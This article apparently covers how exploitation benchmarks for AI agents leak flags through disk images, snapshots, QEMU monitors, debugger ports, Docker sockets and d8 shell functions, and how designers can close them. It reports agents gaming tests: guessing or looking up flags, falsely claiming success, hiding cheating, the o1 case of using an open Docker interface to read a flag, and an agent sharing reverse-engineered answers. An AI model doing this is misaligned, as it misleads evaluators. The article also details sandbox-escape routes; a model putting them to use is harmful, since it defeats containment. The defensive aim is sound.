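# Grader leaks in kernel, browser and sandbox-escape tests of AI agents

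## How exploitation tests decide that an agent has succeeded

An exploitation test measures whether an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and read their output) can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Exploiting a flaw means making the software do something its security rules forbid, such as opening another user's files or running code with privileges the attacker should not have. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) names two uses for the results, both of which are harmed by inflated scores: deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, and choosing a model for professional security work.

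A program called the harness usually decides whether the agent has succeeded. It starts the target, connects the agent to it and records the result. It typically checks only for a flag, a secret string that the designer has hidden where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. If the agent can get the flag without attacking anything, the test has a grader leak, and the harness will wrongly record a break-in.

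### Targets and boundaries

The harder tests target kernels, browser engines, and containers or virtual machines. The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It controls the memory and the hardware and decides what every other program may do, so whoever takes it over controls the machine. A browser engine runs the code that web pages send; in Chromium-based browsers, V8, Google's JavaScript engine, does this. Containers and virtual machines both isolate programs. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the system, using namespaces. Each namespace gives the processes inside it their own version of one thing, such as the file system, the list of running processes or the network. A container still shares its kernel with the host, the machine outside. A virtual machine is an imitation computer with its own kernel. The system inside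 it is the guest, and the machine that runs it is again the host.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 898 real vulnerabilities, including 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, and each target has a boundary that the agent has to cross. In the kernel tests, the agent starts as a process with few privileges, and the flag is on a raw storage device. Linux lets an ordinary process act as root, the all-powerful account, inside its own namespace, but that limited root cannot open the device, so the agent needs privileges that hold outside its sandbox. In the V8 tests, the agent sends scripts to the engine and has to corrupt it so that it runs a small helper program, which has root privileges and can read the flag.

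For a container, the boundary lies between a shell (a command line) inside it and a file on the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) sets the task of crossing this boundary in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench. For a virtual machine, the boundary lies between the guest and the host, and the agent has to break the program that runs the guest.

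Some tests run inside a virtual machine without testing whether the agent can escape it. Wang and colleagues run every kernel target inside one, with the flag in the guest. Marchand and colleagues run their containers inside one, so that an agent that escapes its container is still in an isolated system. The virtual machine's boundary still matters in both cases, because anything that can read across it can read the flag.

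### Flags and escape markers

An agent's own report of success cannot replace a flag when comparing models, because some models falsely claim success far more often than others. Marchand and colleagues had a language model read one record for each pairing of model and task and check the failed attempts for false claims of success. DeepSeek-R1 made such a claim in 86.7% of its failed attempts, GPT-OSS-120B in 66.7% and GPT-5.2 in 30.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made none. The benchmark has only 18 tasks, so each percentage rests on a handful of records and the exact values deserve little weight.

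Agents' own accounts of how they got a result are also unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, in cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A flag avoids these problems because the harness only has to check whether two strings match. This works only if nobody can guess the string. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records of Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges taken from human competitions. It reported in November 2025 that every model had tried to guess a flag on at least one task and that no guess had succeeded. Wang and colleagues generate the flags dynamically, so that a string from an earlier run or a published solution is of no use.

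In some tests, the agent must change something rather than read something. The agent is counted as successful if it leaves an escape marker, which is a file or other change outside the sandbox. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications, uses a similar method. The agent proves its exploit by causing a specified effect on a server, such as creating a particular file, and the scoring system keeps checking for that effect.

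A marker is weaker evidence than a flag. The flag is secret, so an agent that returns it must have encountered it or a copy. The designer has to tell the agent what marker to produce, so a marker is good evidence only if nothing but a real escape could have put it where it was found.

### The path condition

Reaching the flag is good evidence of an exploit only if every path to it from the agent's starting privileges passes through the intended vulnerability, the flaw that the test asks the agent to exploit.

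It helps to draw this as a graph. Each node is something an agent might control or read, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever has A can get B. Take a small kernel test. The agent has an ordinary user's shell in a guest. A flaw in the guest's kernel would let it become guest root. The flag is in a file on the guest's disk that only root may open. And the disk, as is common for virtual machines, is really one large unencrypted file on the host. That gives five nodes:

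- agent's shell → guest root → guest disk → flag
- host file holding the disk → flag

The arrow from the shell to guest root requires the exploit. Root can then read the whole disk, including the flag. The host file also has an arrow to the flag because it contains every byte of the disk, and the guest's file permissions don't restrict a program that reads those bytes from outside. But no arrow leads to the host file from anything the agent holds, so the only path from the shell to the flag starts with the exploit, and the condition is met.

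Now suppose that the harness shares a host folder with the guest, so that the agent has somewhere to save its work, and that the disk file happens to lie in that folder with read permission for everyone. One readable file adds one arrow, and with it a new path:

- agent's shell → host file holding the disk → flag

The agent can search the file for text that looks like a flag and submit what it finds. The harness then receives the correct string and records a kernel exploit, even though the agent has not exploited the kernel and still cannot get root in the guest.

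An equivalent condition is easier to check. If every arrow that uses the intended vulnerability is deleted, the flag should no longer be reachable from the shell. This takes a minute to check on paper, but the drawing contains only the arrows the designer thought of. A working reference exploit proves that one path exists, but no single run can prove that there are no others. The designer can also make the deletion in the real target by patching the vulnerability, then run the test again. If the agent still gets the flag, it used another route. If it doesn't, that shows only that this agent did not find another route on this attempt.

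A weaker form of the condition requires only that every path pass through *some* exploit of the target. Wang and colleagues design their flags to meet something like this weaker form, so that no legitimate interface can reach the flag and getting it requires unauthorised code execution. They removed several convenience functions from the V8 test shell because a script could have called them to fetch the flag without an exploit. For the stronger form, they have a second agent judge the route instead of relying on the flag.

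### Four things that go by the name of cheating

Writers on these tests use "cheating" for at least four different events, and they call for different repairs.

A **grader leak** breaks even the weaker condition, because an agent can reach the flag or marker without exploiting the target. CAISI encountered one on Cybench, where agents found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file they could access. Markers can leak too. In one CVE-Bench attack, the agent must trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents could contact the server themselves because they were on the same internal network. When the developers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

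With a **substitute vulnerability**, the agent breaks the target through a real flaw other than the one it was given, so only the stronger condition fails. Wang and colleagues saw this often. In the more common pattern, an agent studying its assigned flaw found a more powerful one nearby and switched to it.

With a **forged success signal**, the agent produces something that the grader wrongly accepts as the sign of success, without any path to the flag or marker. Another CVE-Bench attack works by making a database pause, and the grader looked for the pause instruction in the database's log. An agent could pass by writing the instruction anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%. A long random flag is hard to forge this way unless the agent can tamper with the grader.

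Finally, an agent may use an **answer found outside the test**. CAISI's records show GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough of a Cybench challenge, searching it for text in the flag's format and submitting the match. *CTFusion* (2026) distinguishes lookup during the test from contamination, where the model memorised the material in training. Cutting the internet connection prevents only the lookup. Fresh flags make an old flag useless in both cases, but a remembered method still works. An agent that follows one may exploit the intended vulnerability and so meet the path condition, even though the test is then measuring recall more than skill.

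It is disputed whether a substitute vulnerability counts as a grader leak, because the agent has shown a real ability to exploit software, though not the ability the designer set out to measure. The two can be hard to tell apart. One CVE-Bench task called for a specially crafted request that would send a server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, causing a real outage without using the named flaw. Whether this counts as exploiting the server depends on what one thinks the server ought to withstand.

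Published categories divide cases differently from these four. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, use two: solution contamination, where the agent accesses information that gives the solution away, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring system without doing the intended task. The leaked configuration file and the downloaded walkthrough both count as solution contamination, although the first is a fault in the test's own files and the second comes from the open web. Kouremetis and colleagues do separate web searches from what they call infrastructure probing, which includes reading flags or scoring files in the agent's own sandbox. They sensibly allow an instruction to read the flag file when it is part of an exploit sent to the target, since the target then executes it as the last step of a real attack.

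These choices affect the reported rates. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report it in 37.1% of passes (78 of 210) on 23 Cybench challenges with no instruction against cheating. The two figures use different denominators and models. The higher one also pools leaks with web lookups and includes any pass whose record contains a cheating attempt, so it is not a rate of grader leaks. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of flags backed by a demonstrated exploit, which was 62–87% on four sets of ordinary security challenges. Not all the remaining flags came from cheating. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's own reasoning and judged that the agent had worked out 115 of them.

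A grader leak is different from cheating, which AISI defines as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut. The leak is a property of the test, so it exists whether or not any agent exploits it.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues generalize these problems in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two requirements that must both hold for a score to reflect capability. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the test is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that a positive result from the grader indicates that the agent completed the task.

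Under this scheme, the open route to the forbidden server in CVE-Bench was a failure of task validity, since agents without the skill being tested could complete the task. The benchmark's other fault, the pause instruction in the log, was a failure of outcome validity, since the grader credited an attack that might not have taken place. Task validity can also fail when a task is impossible. Marchand and colleagues guard against this with a reference solution for every task. Wang and colleagues lack a ground-truth exploit for each task and acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

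Marchand and colleagues adopt both requirements for SandboxEscapeBench, but they file the prevention of shortcuts under outcome validity, whereas the checklist files it under task validity. This is probably not a mistake, because the right category depends on how the task is defined. If the task is "return the flag", an agent that reads a leaked copy has completed it, and the grader is right to pass it. The fault is that the task was too easy. If the task is "escape through this vulnerability", the same agent has not completed it, and the grader is wrong to pass it. Escaping through a different vulnerability is likewise legitimate under the first definition, but under the second it is a failure that the grader misses because the flag matches.

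## Flags exposed in disk images, snapshots and boot files

Kernel tests are especially prone to grader leaks because the agent needs many of the target's own files. A kernel exploit depends on details that vary between builds, such as the address of a particular variable in memory, and a failed attempt often crashes the machine, so attackers practise on a private copy. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues give the agent the compiled kernel, the script that launches the virtual machine, the source code, the build settings and an input that triggers the flaw.

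Human competitions give players at least as much material. Hack The Box's *uni ctf writeup steam driver*, written by the creator of a kernel challenge, says players received the launch script, the kernel, its configuration and the source code of the vulnerable driver, and calls this typical. For a Windows kernel challenge at hack.lu 2025, players could download the machine's entire disk, about 17 gigabytes, according to the competition team .;,;.'s write-up, *hack.lu 2025* (2026).

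Withholding these files would prevent many leaks, but attacking a target without a copy to study is a different and much harder test. So the designer usually has to give the agent a working copy with only the flag missing. This is easy to get wrong because the flag tends to end up in places other than where the designer put it.

### Flags in supplied filesystems and boot archives

Linux needs a root filesystem, the tree of files that contains its programs and settings. This filesystem can be stored in a disk image, the file that a virtual machine treats as its disk, or in a boot archive, a compressed file that the kernel unpacks into memory as it starts. If the test's designer builds the flag into either one and gives the agent a copy, the agent can read the flag from that copy.

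This requires only read access to the supplied file. Even if the designer made the flag readable only by root, an agent that unpacks the archive in its own workspace owns every extracted file and can read the flag.

This unpacking can be an ordinary part of solving a challenge, as it was in one from the 2022 UTCTF competition. The target had a faulty kernel module that let any user write 248 bytes anywhere in memory, but players needed the address of a certain kernel variable to aim the write. ubcctf's *utctf bloat* (2022) describes one way to find it: unpack the supplied boot archive, edit its password file so that root can log in without a password, repack it and start the practice machine. This gives the player root on the practice machine without an exploit. It is legitimate preparation, but it would have exposed any flag in the archive. The organisers' launch script instead attached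 the flag as a separate drive, and players had to supply their own flag file to run the practice copy.

Other challenges supply a boot archive for the machine that holds the flag. Polop and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Snyk Fetch the Flag CTF 2023 writeup Off the SETUID*, begin by unpacking the boot archive of a machine whose flag is in root's home directory. Feyrer (2026), in *HTB Cyber Apocalypse 2026*, also received a kernel and a boot archive for a target with a flag that only root could read. These designs are sound only if the supplied archive contains a placeholder or no flag. It is unclear how often organisers leave the real flag in the archive by mistake. The UTCTF and Cyber Apocalypse solutions both needed a real kernel exploit.

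AI agents will probably look for exposed flags. Hamin and Edelman cite METR, which evaluates AI models and saw models in software tests gain access to stored answers used to grade their work.

A boot archive also puts the flag in the running target's memory. Wild West Cybersecurity's *Searching for the Flag Directly in Memory* explains that Linux reads the archive's contents into memory, and that most kernel competitions use the archive directly as the root filesystem. Its author used a kernel flaw in a 2023 challenge to read memory and search for text in the flag's format. This took a real exploit, so it was not a grader leak, but the player could read the flag without first becoming root. A designer who wants the flag to prove full control of the machine should therefore keep it out of the archive. A flag in the boot parameters, the settings that a launch script passes to the kernel, can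 be read without any exploit, because Linux normally shows those parameters to every process.

The fix is to build the supplied files without a flag and have the harness generate one when the scored target starts, on a machine the agent can reach only through the entry point under test. Searching the supplied files for the flag's text before release also helps, but the search has to cover the unpacked contents because the text is not normally visible in a compressed archive.

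### Snapshots and overlays

Many harnesses avoid copying a whole disk image for every run by using an overlay, a second file that records only the blocks a run has changed. A snapshot saves a machine's state at one moment so the harness can return to it. If it also includes the memory, the target can resume in seconds instead of booting again.

An overlay or snapshot leaks the flag if it is saved after the harness writes the flag. Suppose a designer boots a clean image with an overlay, writes the flag to root's home directory, checks that everything works and saves a snapshot to start every run from. The agent can safely have the original image, which is still clean, but the overlay and the snapshot both contain the flag.

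Deleting the flag file inside the guest does not reliably remove the flag. Deletion usually marks the file's blocks as free without overwriting them, and any earlier snapshot still has the file intact. Saved memory may contain the flag even when the saved disk does not, because Linux keeps recently used files in memory and the program that generated the flag may have left a copy there.

An agent can find the flag if it has read access to the saved files. It might have that access because the harness keeps the files in a shared folder, or because someone packed them with the practice files. The agent's practice machine might also start from the same snapshot as the target. The designer should save the snapshot before any flag exists, start each run from a fresh overlay, and delete the overlay and any later snapshots when the run ends.

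When a machine is restored from a snapshot that includes memory, it resumes from the saved moment without starting up again. A flag that the guest generated at start-up is therefore the same in every restored copy, unless the harness writes a new one after each restore.

safety-research's *AgentEscapeBench*, a benchmark of escapes from Docker (a widely used container system), V8 and other sandboxes, gets the order right. The agent develops its exploit in one virtual machine, and the harness tests the exploit in another. safety-research's *Proof Mechanics* gives the steps. When the agent stops working, the harness pauses its machine and boots a second one from a fresh overlay of the same prepared image. Only then does it supply the flag. It runs the agent's exploit, searches the output for the flag and shuts the second machine down. If the exploit failed, the agent gets the output back and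 can try again. The prepared image never contains the flag, so the agent can search its own copy as thoroughly as it likes.

According to safety-research's *Cluster design*, the agent's machine and the scoring machine run in the same pod, a unit whose members normally share a network address. Pausing the agent's machine also keeps anything the agent left running there from contacting the scoring machine while the flag exists.

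For V8, the harness passes the flag into the engine's memory and never writes it to disk. The flag sits outside the region meant to confine scripts, so a script that prints it must have read past that boundary. The flag therefore can't leak through the disk image or the overlay, but a snapshot of the machine's memory would still capture it.

### Disks read through device files

Linux represents a disk as a device file, through which a process can read the disk's raw bytes. A process that can open the device file can search the whole disk for the flag, whatever the flag file's permissions.

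In a kernel test, one wrong permission inside the guest is enough to expose the flag. The disk's device file might be readable by everyone, or by a group that includes the agent's account. To prevent this, the designer can restrict the device file to root and keep the agent's account out of any group that can read disks.

Containers complicate this because they share a kernel with the host, and that kernel has access to the host's disks. Linux divides root's power into separate privileges called capabilities. One of them, CAP_MKNOD, lets a process create a device file for any disk whose identifying numbers it knows, and the kernel lists those numbers. Docker grants this capability by default. A separate rule, the device cgroup, normally protects the host's disks by limiting which devices a container may open, regardless of file permissions.

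Marchand and colleagues publish a trajectory from SandboxEscapeBench in which an agent tried this route. Claude Opus 4.5, running as root in a container, first looked for a way to control Docker and found none. It then listed the disks and saw the three partitions of the virtual machine outside the container. It created a device file for the largest one, but got the error "Operation not permitted" when it tried to open the file with a filesystem tool. It also tried to mount the partition and failed.

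The published record does not give the cause, but it was most likely the device cgroup. Docker's default rules let a container create such a file but not open the disk, which matches the trajectory. Ordinary file permissions would usually have produced "Permission denied" instead. Marchand and colleagues call the container privileged, which in Docker usually means that nearly all restrictions are off. However, the transcript shows only Docker's default capabilities plus CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, which lets a process ignore read permissions on files. The designers had added that capability as the intended weakness, and the model later found it and used it to read the flag from the same partition it had failed to open.

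If the device file had opened, the harness would have recorded the same success. In another task in the benchmark, however, the container is privileged and mounting the host's filesystems is part of the intended solution, so device access has to be checked separately for each task. In one kernel task, the designers removed CAP_MKNOD after a model took an unintended route. This stops the agent from creating a device file but not from opening an existing one, so the device cgroup still matters.

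One trajectory can't show how often agents try this, but it suggests that a capable agent may test the disks early, as part of ordinary exploration. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 similarly tried to read the flag file directly on a remote V8 target, failed, and went back to building its exploit.

### ExploitGym's flag device

ExploitGym's kernel tests combine several of these protections. The agent works in its own container and attacks a remote target. Each connection gets its own virtual machine, and the agent can ask a controller to reset the target to a clean state. Inside the virtual machine, the agent's process runs in a sandbox that limits its capabilities and namespaces. The flag is stored on a separate virtual disk, which is a raw block device.

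The separate disk matters partly because Wang and colleagues reused the same root filesystem and boot archive across their kernel tests. They took both from kernelCTF, Google's programme for collecting kernel exploits, and also used them for kernel flaws from another source. A flag built into those files could have leaked across the whole kernel set. A separate disk also lets the harness change the flag without rebuilding anything.

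The design also has to account for user namespaces, in which an ordinary process can act as root. In one setting, Wang and colleagues let the agent's process create one, which gives it access to more of the kernel and so to more possible flaws. The process then has root's user ID, 0, inside the namespace, so that ID alone doesn't prove that it has gained root outside.

Such a process cannot open the flag's disk because the kernel checks file ownership against the user ID the process has outside its namespace. User ID 0 inside might correspond to the ordinary user ID 1000 outside. When the process tries to open the device file, the kernel compares the file's real owner with user 1000 and denies access. The process's capabilities apply only to things that belong to its namespace, and the disk does not. The process also cannot create its own device file for the disk, since Linux requires CAP_MKNOD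 in the initial namespace, the one in which the guest started.

Putting the flag on a raw device keeps it out of the shared filesystem and the boot archive. It gives no extra protection against a namespace's root user, because a normal file readable only by real root would block that user too. The flag can also still end up in memory, since Linux may read a disk's first blocks at start-up to look for a partition table, and a short flag could well be in those blocks.

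The agent needs a kernel exploit to reach the flag only if the sandbox leaves it without any other privilege that opens the device. Under Linux's usual rules, any of these could do so:

- user ID 0 in the initial namespace, which normally owns the device file
- membership of the group that owns the device file, often called "disk"
- CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE or CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, which bypass the permission check
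- CAP_FOWNER or CAP_CHOWN, which let a process change the file's permissions or its owner
- CAP_MKNOD, which lets a process create a second device file for the same disk

The capabilities on this list matter only if the process holds them in the initial user namespace. A device cgroup that denies access to the disk would block every entry. Hiding the device file from the sandbox would block most of them, but not CAP_MKNOD, which lets a process create its own device file. Other capabilities, such as the one for loading kernel modules, expose the flag indirectly by giving the process control of the kernel. A designer can test the list by starting a process with exactly the agent's privileges and user namespaces enabled, then trying to open the device from it.

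### One flag for practice and scoring

A flag can also leak when the practice copy contains the same flag as the scored target. The UTCTF players could gain root on their practice machine by editing a file. If that machine had contained the live flag, they could have read it there and submitted it without attacking the server. An agent is supposed to have this control over its own copy, and restricting it would damage the test, so the fix is to give the two machines different flags or leave the practice copy without one.

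The flag should also change between runs. In AgentEscapeBench, the harness generates a new flag for each sample (a single attempt by one model at one task) and keeps it for all the scoring rounds in that attempt. This seems frequent enough, since an agent can learn the flag only by extracting it from a scoring machine. Reusing the flag for another agent would be riskier, because the first agent's records or leftover files might contain it.

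A long random flag also protects against repeated guessing. In SandboxEscapeBench, DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt, and 94 in the worst case. AgentEscapeBench's flags have 32 hexadecimal digits, so there are 16<sup>32</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible flags. The chance of 94 different guesses including the right one would be about 3 in 10<sup>37</sup>.

The flag printed in the Claude Opus 4.5 trajectory, by contrast, is a short joke in English. Someone probably wrote it by hand, and handwritten flags often stay the same from run to run. If this one does, a later model trained on the paper could submit it without escaping the container. Marchand and colleagues also keep a private set of tasks, which would limit the damage if those tasks use different flags.

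Even a freshly generated flag can leak if the agent works out how the harness generates it. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym in July 2026, one agent reverse-engineered the answers it needed within hours and shared its method with the other agents. The harness should draw the flag from the operating system's random number generator at the start of each run, and nothing the agent can access should contain the flag or the means to recompute it.

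## Flags exposed through machine monitors and debugging interfaces

A running target can leak its flag even if the flag is random, freshly generated and absent from every file the agent receives. Operators need interfaces for controlling a virtual machine or container from outside, for example to restart it, attach a disk or find out why it crashed. These interfaces bypass the target's own defences by design, so an agent that can reach one can take the flag without exploiting anything.

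### The QEMU monitor

ExploitGym runs its kernel targets in QEMU, a program for running virtual machines, and human competitions typically do the same. Commands typed into QEMU's control console, the QEMU monitor, go to QEMU, not the guest. They can pause the guest, read its memory, change its disks or save a snapshot, and the guest's passwords, file permissions and kernel protections do not restrict them.

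A common launch setting can give an agent the monitor by accident. QEMU normally shows the guest's screen in a window, which is useless to a harness that only exchanges text. Designers therefore often turn graphics off and give the agent a shell over the guest's serial port, a simple line that carries text. With graphics off, according to QEMU's manual, the serial port and the monitor both use the QEMU process's standard input and output by default. They then share one line, and QEMU's list of keyboard shortcuts includes one that switches from the guest's console to the monitor. An agent can send the same keystrokes over its connection, which adds this path:

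- agent's serial line → QEMU monitor → guest's memory and disks → flag

Human competitors know that flags can be read through the QEMU monitor. CTF Wiki, a Chinese reference work on security competitions, has a page on the technique, *利用 QEMU Monitor 读取 flag* ("Using the QEMU monitor to read the flag"), and Wild West Cybersecurity hosts an English version. The page advises challenge authors to always disable the monitor. It adds that the monitor can run commands on the host, so a player can also use it to escape the virtual machine. The page doesn't show how often organisers leave the monitor open.

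The monitor can do this because many of its commands make QEMU open files or start other programs on the host, according to the *Security* chapter of QEMU's documentation. One command attaches a file to the guest as a disk, and it works on any file that QEMU can open. Unless the designer has confined QEMU, for example with namespaces, anyone with access to the monitor has the same powers as the account that runs QEMU.

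Confining QEMU is good practice but does little to protect the flag. In a kernel test, QEMU needs access to the memory and disks that hold the flag to run the guest. In a test of escape from the virtual machine, an agent that breaks QEMU gets only QEMU's privileges, so the designer normally has to put the flag where QEMU can read it. For real deployments, QEMU's developers recommend that the QEMU process have access only to what the guest can already access, so that a guest gains nothing by escaping. An escape test can't follow that advice, and an agent can use an open monitor to read whatever a successful exploit could have read.

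An agent that uses an open monitor has arguably found a real weakness in the setup, but it has not found one in QEMU. In *doc*, a developer's note on why the documentation needed a warning about the monitor, Berrangé called an unauthenticated monitor on a network port a very serious configuration error by the user, not a security flaw in QEMU. By that reasoning, the agent has not exploited a substitute vulnerability, because the software worked as intended and the fault lies in the harness. This seems right for a test of kernel or QEMU exploitation, but a test of whether agents can spot badly configured machines might reasonably count using the monitor as a success.

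The simplest fix is to disable the monitor in the launch settings. QEMU also has an option that leaves out all its default devices, including the monitor, so that the designer can add back only what the test needs. Changing the shortcut does not help, because the manual lists only 26 control keys and an agent can try them all in seconds. Disabling the monitor normally removes the other shortcuts too, because the line is no longer shared. One of those shortcuts can write a run's temporary disk changes to the original image, where they could affect later runs.

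To confirm the fix, a tester should connect to the scored target exactly as the agent will, try the switching shortcut with every control key, and check that only the guest responds. Testing the practice copy is not enough, because its launch script may differ. The tester should also list the sockets and ports that QEMU has open on the host, since a probe from the agent's side can miss an interface in an unexpected place.

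Some tests have to give the participant access to some of the monitor's functions. hxp's competition at the 38C3 conference included three challenges on AMD SEV, a processor feature meant to protect a virtual machine from its host. Players acted as a hostile host, using a fixed list of commands that included reading and writing physical memory. hxp fixed the list partly to limit easier unintended exploits. An AI test that needs such access could use a similar list instead of exposing the whole monitor.

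### Remote debugger ports

A debugger lets a developer stop a running program and examine or change its memory. QEMU can accept a connection from GDB, a standard debugger, and give it this control over the whole guest. QEMU's *GDB usage* explains that the debugger can read and change the guest's physical memory, and that anyone who connects can run arbitrary code in the guest. The connection has no authentication or encryption, so an agent only has to reach the port to do the same.

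Sometimes the debugger gives control of the host as well. QEMU can run a guest directly on the processor, using hardware virtualisation, or translate the guest's instructions in software. Its developers do not consider software translation a security boundary and don't currently treat flaws in that mode as security bugs. They also warn that a debugger connection in that mode allows code to run on the host. Hardware virtualisation is therefore the better choice for testing virtual-machine escape, because even a real exploit against the software mode would be weaker evidence of skill.

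Debugger ports are easy to leave open because people developing kernel exploits need them. pwn.college, a site that teaches security through exercises, tells learners to add one to the launch script in practice mode. The script for the Hack The Box kernel challenge described earlier disables the monitor but enables the debugger port. This is useful on a player's own copy and would be a leak only if the live server used the same setting and players could reach the port.

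Designers can also easily misjudge who can reach the port, because the shorthand option for opening it does not specify a network address. QEMU's manual describes the usual configuration as a local socket, but it elsewhere lists all of the machine's network interfaces as the default for a listening socket with no address. A designer should assume the port is reachable on all of them until a test shows otherwise.

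Blocking internet access does not prevent flags from leaking through machine monitors and debugging interfaces. ExploitGym (Wang et al.) lets each agent reach only Docker's internal network by default, plus an approved list of sites for installing packages and building V8. This is a sensible defence against looking up answers. But the agent must connect to the target to attack it, so the same network could also let it reach a debugger port on the target's machine.

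The fix is to leave the debugger out of the scored target's launch settings and allow it on the agent's private copy. Keeping the private copy's debugger settings in a separate file makes them harder to copy into the scored target by mistake. Tests that deliberately give the agent a debugger, such as KEX-bench, need another way to judge success. To check the fix, a tester can scan every port on the target's machine from the agent's container while the target is running, since someone may have moved the debugger from its usual port.

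Semihosting, a debugging feature, lets guests on ARM and several other processor types use the host's files directly. According to QEMU's manual, it should be used only with trusted guests. By default only privileged code in the guest can use it, but that is little protection in an escape test where the agent starts as guest root, because root can usually load code into the guest's kernel. The feature is off unless the designer enables it, and it should stay off. A tester can confirm that it is off by checking the launch settings and then trying to read a harmless host file from a guest with the agent's starting privileges.

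### Management sockets and the o1 case

Large harnesses control their machines with programs instead of typed commands. QEMU provides a second monitor interface for this, QMP, which exchanges structured messages over a socket and is as powerful as the typed one. Docker's management interface lets a program start containers and run commands in them. A program can also use it to start a container with the host's whole filesystem attached, so access to the interface is usually equivalent to root access on the host.

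OpenAI described a leak through Docker's interface in the 2024 system card for its o1 model. The model was attempting a competition task whose target had failed to start. As Marchand and colleagues recount, it scanned the network and found a misconfigured Docker interface on the machine hosting the evaluation. It used this to start containers and read protected files, including the flag.

The target was down, so the flag could not be evidence of an exploit. The failed target made the intended task impossible, but the open interface still exposed the flag. Closing the interface alone would have made the run fail, and that result would have been just as uninformative. The harness should check that the target is working before the run starts and again before it accepts a flag.

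The case also suggests an easy test for leaks. A designer can switch the target off, leave the flag and the rest of the harness in place, and ask a capable agent to find the flag. Any correct answer reveals a leak, because the agent has no running target to exploit. This test is stricter than patching the intended vulnerability, since an agent could still exploit other flaws in a patched target. However, it misses leaks that exist only while the target is running, such as a monitor on a shared serial line, so a designer needs both checks.

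Current models find open management interfaces easily. An exposed Docker socket is one of the deliberate weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, so using it is the correct solution. Marchand and colleagues report that large frontier models had high success rates on this group of tasks, which they estimate would take a security professional less than half an hour. Many runs cost about a dollar. A designer should expect an agent to find the same interface if someone leaves it open by accident.

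For QEMU's monitor, the developers recommend a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file and accepts connections only from the same machine. They advise against a network port unless it has both encryption and access control. Two further precautions matter when an agent is nearby:

- The socket file must not be in a folder that the agent's container can open, because a process in the container could connect through it. QEMU's example for the debugger puts its socket in the machine's shared temporary folder, which would be a poor choice if the container can see that folder.
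- A port that accepts connections only from the host itself may still be open to the guest. In QEMU's user-mode networking, a guest can normally reach such ports through its virtual gateway, unless the designer restricts the network.

The strongest arrangement puts the management interface on a separate machine or network that the agent cannot reach. Even if the agent's container has to run on the same machine as Docker, it does not need access to Docker's socket. In SandboxEscapeBench, the harness passes the agent's commands into the container from outside, and only the tasks about exposed sockets require a socket inside the container.

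A tester should confirm the closure from the agent's container, and also from inside the guest if the agent has a shell there. The tester looks for socket files and scans the host and gateway addresses. A password-protected service should still count as a finding, since Marchand and colleagues found that models got into their virtual machine through default logins.

### File and program functions in browser tests

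V8 tests have a similar problem inside the target. V8 cannot run scripts by itself, so tests usually load it in d8, a command-line shell made for developing and testing the engine. d8 gives scripts functions that web pages don't have, including ones that read files and run programs.

When Wang and colleagues removed the functions that could fetch the flag, they kept three that real bug reports need:

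- **setTimeout**, which schedules code to run later
- **Worker**, which runs a second script in parallel and is needed for race conditions, flaws that appear only when two threads act in a particular order
- **d8.serializer**, which converts objects to bytes and back, and which some bugs depend on

Removing these as well would have made the shell smaller, but it would have made some of the vulnerabilities impossible to trigger. The designer has to close the shortcuts while keeping the task solvable, and the bug reports are a good way to decide what to keep.

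Wang and colleagues removed the functions by changing the program's source code. Deleting them with a script at start-up would be weaker, because each worker starts with its own fresh set of built-in functions and could bring the deleted ones back. A tester can confirm the removal by using the agent's normal entry point to submit a script that lists every function available in both the main script and a worker, then comparing the output with the approved list.

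Among ordinary programs, Wang and colleagues excluded script interpreters that already gave their input access to a shell or to files, such as mruby, a compact version of Ruby. Many of their targets come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs, and an interpreter's input is a script. If that script can run shell commands, an agent can get the flag by writing an ordinary script, without exploiting the memory flaw.

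ExploitGym does not explain why it patched d8 but excluded these interpreters. The reason is probably that one set of changes to d8 serves every V8 task, while each interpreter would need its own. As a result, ExploitGym does not measure how well agents exploit memory flaws in the excluded programs. A tester can check whether any such target was missed by sending each remaining one a harmless script that tries to create a file. If the file appears, the target needs patching or removal.

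In tests that use a complete browser, testers should also check Chromium's remote debugging interface, which automation tools often use to open pages and run scripts in them. An agent that reaches this interface can control the browser without exploiting it, and may be able to open local files that the browser's account can read. The harness can turn the interface off or connect to it through a private pipe instead of a network port. As with QEMU's debugger, the tester should then scan for open ports from the agent's container while the browser is running.

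## Flags exposed by kernel modules, privileges and file permissions

An agent can also get a flag without a kernel exploit if its account on the target has more power than the designer intended. For example, the account may be able to use ordinary Linux features that let a privileged user put code into the kernel or make root run a chosen program.

### Loadable kernel modules

A loadable kernel module is compiled code that Linux adds to a running kernel, usually to support a device, a filesystem or a network protocol. Once loaded, it is part of the kernel, so it can read all of the machine's memory and disks and give any process root's privileges. The kernel runs a module's start-up function as soon as the module loads, so loading a module is enough to run its author's code.

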